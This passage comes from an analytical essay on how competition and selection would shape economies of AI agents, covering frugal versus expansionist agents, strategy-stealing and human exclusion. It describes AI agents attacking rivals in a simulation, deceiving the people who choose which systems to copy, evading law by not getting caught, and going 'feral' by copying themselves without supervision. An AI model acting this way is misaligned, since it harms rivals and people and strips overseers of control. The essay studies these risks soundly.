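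Drexler mainly argues that expansion makes greed less worthwhile. Suppose two parties each hold half of a fixed supply, and each party's satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of its holdings. A party that increases its share to 90 per cent gains 0.59 in satisfaction. If the supply is about to grow a thousandfold, each party gains 6.91 from an equal split, while a party that takes 90 per cent gains 7.50. Taking the larger share adds less than a tenth to the gain and risks a war. If the supply grew by only 50 per cent, taking the larger share would more than double the gain, from 0.41 to 0.99.

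This is a good reason to expect less conflict among agents whose wants level off, but it does not apply to an agent that values growth for its own sake.

### Agents that burn resources for speed

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether agents with good values could compete with agents of that kind. He started from an assumption that the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It holds that whatever an AI with bad aims could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain similar influence. For example, an agent that wants happiness and an agent that wants paperclips would build factories, raise money and defend themselves in the same ways. They would differ only in how they finally used their resources, so neither would have a competitive advantage.

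Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust-like" agent, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner. An agent that wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips could match that speed only by burning the resources it wants to make into paperclips.

Bargaining doesn't solve this either. Two agents that both have a use for resources can agree not to waste them in a race, but the locust doesn't regard burning resources as a waste, so it has no reason to agree.

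Carlsmith presents this only as a possibility. He acknowledges that he chose the rival to make the assumption fail, and that the physics of space travel may not let agents gain speed this way. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on this kind of competition, but warns that the power to impose them would itself be dangerous.

The value of a small speed advantage depends on where the agents start. Suppose a locust travels 1 per cent faster than its rival, and whoever reaches a site first keeps it. If they start at opposite ends of a line of sites, they meet near the middle and the locust gets 50.25 per cent of the sites. If they start from the same place and head in the same direction, the locust reaches every site first and can take nearly everything. If the locust burns half of each site's resources to go faster, then starting from opposite ends leaves it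 with about 25 per cent of the original resources and its rival with 49.75 per cent.

Once every site is claimed, the locust gains nothing more by being first. If claims are permanent, it keeps the extra sites its speed won. If claims can be challenged and both agents have equal access to the resource, burning resources for speed becomes a handicap, because the locust needs a richer supply to replace its losses. The ecological rule works against this waste, but a capable locust could stop burning resources once there were no sites left to claim and still want to grow. It would then be an ordinary unbounded agent, and its survival would depend on its break-even level.

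### Force and property

The theory's premise that agents interact only by using up a resource is doubtful for agents that can plan, because they could also attack a rival's equipment or lock the rival out of a market. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated world, 9 to 14 per cent of the actions of agents under moderate pressure to survive were attacks. The agents had no instructions on how to behave. The attacks disappeared in a version where every agent survived and competed only to reproduce. The percentages are a poor guide to more advanced agents, but the difference between the two versions suggests that the rules of an economy could strongly affect how often its agents fight.

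Even moderate violence can eliminate an agent with a low break-even level. Suppose the capped frugal agent holds its 50 units, and the expansionist has drawn the resource down to 1.11 and begins to destroy part of its rival's stock. At that resource level, the frugal agent can rebuild at most about 16 per cent of its stock a day. If the expansionist destroys more than that, the frugal agent disappears, even though it needs less than a quarter as much of the resource to break even. If the expansionist takes the stock for its own use, it can survive at an even lower resource level, and the frugal agent can withstand only smaller losses.

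Secure property has the opposite effect. If a wasteful agent owns a large enough private supply, its break-even level no longer matters, because it can keep the 50 units it wants however far unbounded rivals draw down the shared resource. It could also keep them with first access in the model of leftovers.

For this to work, the agent must own the supply as well as the stock. An agent that owns its servers but buys electricity on the open market can still fail if its rivals bid up the price. The agent also needs enough money or power to enforce its rights.

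Growth makes enforcement harder for a capped agent. In the earlier example of a growing economy, a tenfold increase in supply left the capped agent with 5 per cent of all stock. If both agents put the same share of their stock into fighting, the expansionist would commit 19 times as much. The capped agent would be safe only if attacking took more than 19 times as many resources as defending. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* maintains that defence can be stable even when resources are very unequal, but gives no detailed argument for this. If it is wrong, restraint becomes more dangerous as the economy grows.

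### Losses that change or stop

Losses are unlikely to be steady in an economy of AI agents, because how fast an agent's hardware becomes obsolete depends partly on how fast its rivals innovate. The faster grower could gain the advantage during a burst of innovation and lose it to the frugal agent again when innovation slows.

An AI agent can also reduce its loss rate to almost zero by being stored on a disk, which takes few resources. Some bacteria do something similar by forming spores. In the equations, a losing competitor's stock cannot shrink faster than its loss rate, so an expansionist could lose all its hardware and still persist as a stored program. If a new source of energy or computing power became available years later, whoever held the copy could restart it and use its speed. The frugal agents' victory would then last only as long as resources stayed scarce.

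### Thrift is a technique

A bigger problem for the hopeful lesson is that an expansionist agent can learn to be frugal. In the energy economy of Hansen and colleagues, small models lasted longer largely because they wrote less. A developer could train an expansionist to write less without changing its goals. That agent would be both frugal and unbounded, the combination that wins in the worked example.

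People who disagree about much else agree that AI designs are easy to copy. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects corporations with less capable designs to copy more capable ones. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists instant replication across organisations as one way selection among AI agents differs from selection among people. Drexler observes in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) that research teams can immediately adopt each other's useful innovations, whereas bats will never share the wings of birds. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, call this horizontal transmission and argue that it makes evolution by natural selection a less useful model for AI.

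Here the ruthless agent copies the modest one, which is the reverse of the situation in Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which concerns whether well-intentioned agents can copy ruthless ones.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. That difficulty probably protects thrifty agents less than it seems to, since someone who obtains a program can run it without understanding it. Secrecy would protect them better, but only until the program leaked or a rival found the same method independently.

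A frugal, bounded agent can also copy an expansionist agent's speed, so the two might end up equally fast and frugal. But neither can adopt the other's goal without giving up its own. The unbounded agent would then draw the resource down to the level at which both agents break even, where the bounded agent can only just persist.

The best reply is that physics may rule out an agent that is both fast and thrifty. Running a processor faster generally takes a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with roughly the square of the voltage. If speed rises in proportion to voltage, doubling the speed takes four times as much energy per operation and eight times as much power. An agent cannot avoid such a tradeoff by copying a rival's software.

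But an agent can change a processor's speed at any time, running its chips fast while electricity is cheap and slowly once it becomes scarce. The trade-off helps the frugal agent only if the choice is expensive to reverse, for example because the expansionist has built factories for the wrong kind of chip. An expansionist that could convert its equipment before the frugal agent caught up would keep its lead.

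Even if the trade-off between speed and resource needs were irreversible, an agent with unlimited wants could still choose slow, thrifty hardware from the start. The reply therefore supports the claim that frugal agents have an advantage, but it doesn't show that bounded agents have any further advantage.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes pressures both for and against frugality. Because tokens cost money, agents that finish a task with fewer of them spread more widely. But users also ask for harder tasks, which favour agents that reason for longer. The paper compares this second pressure to the biologist Geerat Vermeij's view that evolution has favoured organisms that acquire and use energy faster, but presents the comparison as a way of thinking, not a tested claim. The two pressures are compatible, because an agent could use fewer tokens per task but take on so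 many more tasks that its total consumption keeps rising.

### Who selects the agents

Competition for nutrients determines which species survive in a chemostat, whereas people decide which AI systems to run, at least for now. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will at first control which systems receive computing power, and therefore which lineages spread. As AIs begin to design their successors, a system's success in producing descendants will also shape later systems.

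Hendrycks argues that human control will not prevent selection for selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems already seem to meet all three.

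Corporations and armies compete, so they want the most effective agents, and they delegate more decisions and check fewer of them. An agent told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will generally do better. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them. If he is right, bounded agents would probably lose influence because they stop spreading while others continue. They could still survive, as the capped agent does in a growing economy.

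Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. A population is domesticated in this sense when people control its reproduction, and its traits then depend on what the breeders want.

In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of the joint article for general readers, Boudry (2025) argues that market competition need not take that choice away from individual breeders. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety. He expects customers to reject dangerous AI in the same way.

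The comparison is weaker for unlimited wants than for crashes, because passengers hear about crashes but a buyer may have no way to tell whether an agent would stop at a fixed amount. In Ely and Szentes's model, even a small error in what buyers observe can allow the spread of machines that copy themselves too often. A firm might also want an expansionist agent. If the firm told an AI to increase profits without limit and controlled its copying, the AI would be both domesticated and expansionist. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that a domesticated AI could still be a weapon, just as people have bred some dogs to fight.

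Selection for one trait can also bring others with it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), 20 language-model agents answered arithmetic problems for money. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with instructions adapted from those of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward, apparently because those traits were linked to others that it did reward. This was a small experiment on changes in instructions, but it gives some reason to doubt that customers will get only the traits they pay for.

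An agent that already had selfish aims might hide them from the people choosing which systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich reply that such deception presupposes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but the risk of deception remains if the aims came from somewhere else, such as an owner's instructions.

Drexler questions whether AI systems would have such aims by default. *The Resource Frame* argues that organisms evolved to preserve themselves because they had to survive to reproduce, whereas training adjusts AI systems to perform tasks well. An AI system doesn't need to keep itself running because people can store it and restart it. It may imitate human ambition because it learned from human writing, but Drexler considers this imitation easier to change than a drive that evolution built into every part of an organism. He worries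 more that people will select systems that please them in harmful ways, as some social media feeds already do.

If Drexler is right, many AI agents will have no wants of their own. The competition would then be among their owners, and an owner with unlimited wants could direct millions of agents towards growth.

All three positions allow that AI could become dangerous if people lose control over which systems spread. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They call this "going feral". *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) cites a later article in which Boudry describes evolvable AI as "not yet a Darwinian threat".

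Until then, bounded agents have a better chance under selection by people than under the ecological rule. Owners can keep them running because they are useful or trustworthy, even if they are expensive, and governments can ban unbounded ones.

### How far the AI economy is from equilibrium

The AI economy does not appear to be near equilibrium. Developers are still adding computing capacity, and new models quickly replace older ones. Near equilibrium, new chips and data centres would only replace old ones, because returns would have fallen until owners could barely maintain what they had. The shares held by competing firms would also have almost stopped changing.

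Scarcity can arrive long before equilibrium, so a shortage of chips or electricity doesn't necessarily mean that the late stage has begun. In the worked example, the resource was already scarce while the expansionist still held most of the stock. In an economy, a shortage also raises prices and encourages people to build more power stations and chip factories, which postpones equilibrium further.

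A firm keeps its share only if it can grow as fast as the industry. If the industry's capacity grows by 30 per cent a year and existing hardware loses 20 per cent of its value, the firm must add new hardware worth about half its existing stock just to keep its share. In those conditions, being able to raise money and build quickly matters more than being able to survive on very little.

Selection can also be slow. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of people and AIs and finds that selection may take many human generations if the fittest type starts rare or has only a small advantage. It adds that early alignment may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains. Good behaviour in the first generations of AI agents would therefore be weak evidence of how later generations will behave.

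Hendrycks expects AI generations to be much shorter than human ones, perhaps only minutes. An agent type that starts as one in a million agents and grows 1 per cent faster per generation than the rest needs about 1,400 generations to make up half the population. That takes about a day if a generation lasts a minute, and about 1,400 years if it lasts a year.

Even if agents can copy themselves quickly, the contest between them may be slow, because every running copy needs hardware. If agents rent computing power by the hour, a better competitor could take over within days. If they own data centres and have long contracts for electricity, each type's share may change only as equipment wears out and contracts expire. A new law, a war or an invention could settle the outcome before competition does.

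### What happens to those who need more

Even if frugal agents won at equilibrium, people might not benefit. Suppose people share the resource with the agents and need a level of at least 5 to feed and house themselves. An unbounded frugal agent would draw it down to 0.25, and an expansionist with a higher break-even level would draw it down to 1.11. People could not live at either level, so they would be no better off whichever agent won.

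People could live in an economy where every agent had a cap on its consumption, since the two capped agents in the earlier example left 20 units of the resource unused. A single uncapped newcomer would be enough to use up that remainder. In this example, people are safe only if every agent has a cap, and agents' low resource needs alone would not protect them.

In an economy, this kind of exclusion would appear as low wages and high prices. Suppose an AI can do a day's work on one dollar of electricity. If AI workers are plentiful, no employer will pay a person much more than a dollar for the same work. A person who needs ten dollars a day to live could not survive on that wage. The agents' demand for energy and land could also raise the price of food and housing.

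People without capital did better in the earlier economic models, because a larger capital stock raised their wages. But those models assumed that production still needed human labour, and Carlsmith thinks that people will eventually be uncompetitive at almost all kinds of work.

Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. People could own AI agents that earn money and defend property for them, and live on what the agents provide. Only the agents would have to be competitive. Supporting people would still be an expense that other agents did not have, and he lists the need to protect fragile human bodies among the possible disadvantages of good values.

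Thrift could offset some of that burden. Suppose the frugal agent in the worked example gives people 40 per cent of everything it takes in and uses the rest for growth and replacement. Its break-even level doubles from 0.25 to 0.50, which is still below the expansionist's 1.11. With a supply level of 100, the frugal agent wins and people receive about 4 units a day. It could give away up to 62 per cent before the expansionist could enter. An agent that is sufficiently more frugal than its rival can therefore support people and still win, which may be the most hopeful application of the ecological rule.

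The frugal agent can go on supporting people only while its lead lasts. If a rival copies its methods and gives nothing away, the rival has a lower break-even level and drives it out. People would then need secure ownership of enough land, energy and computing power to live on, because they could not outbid or outlast a competitor that needs so little.
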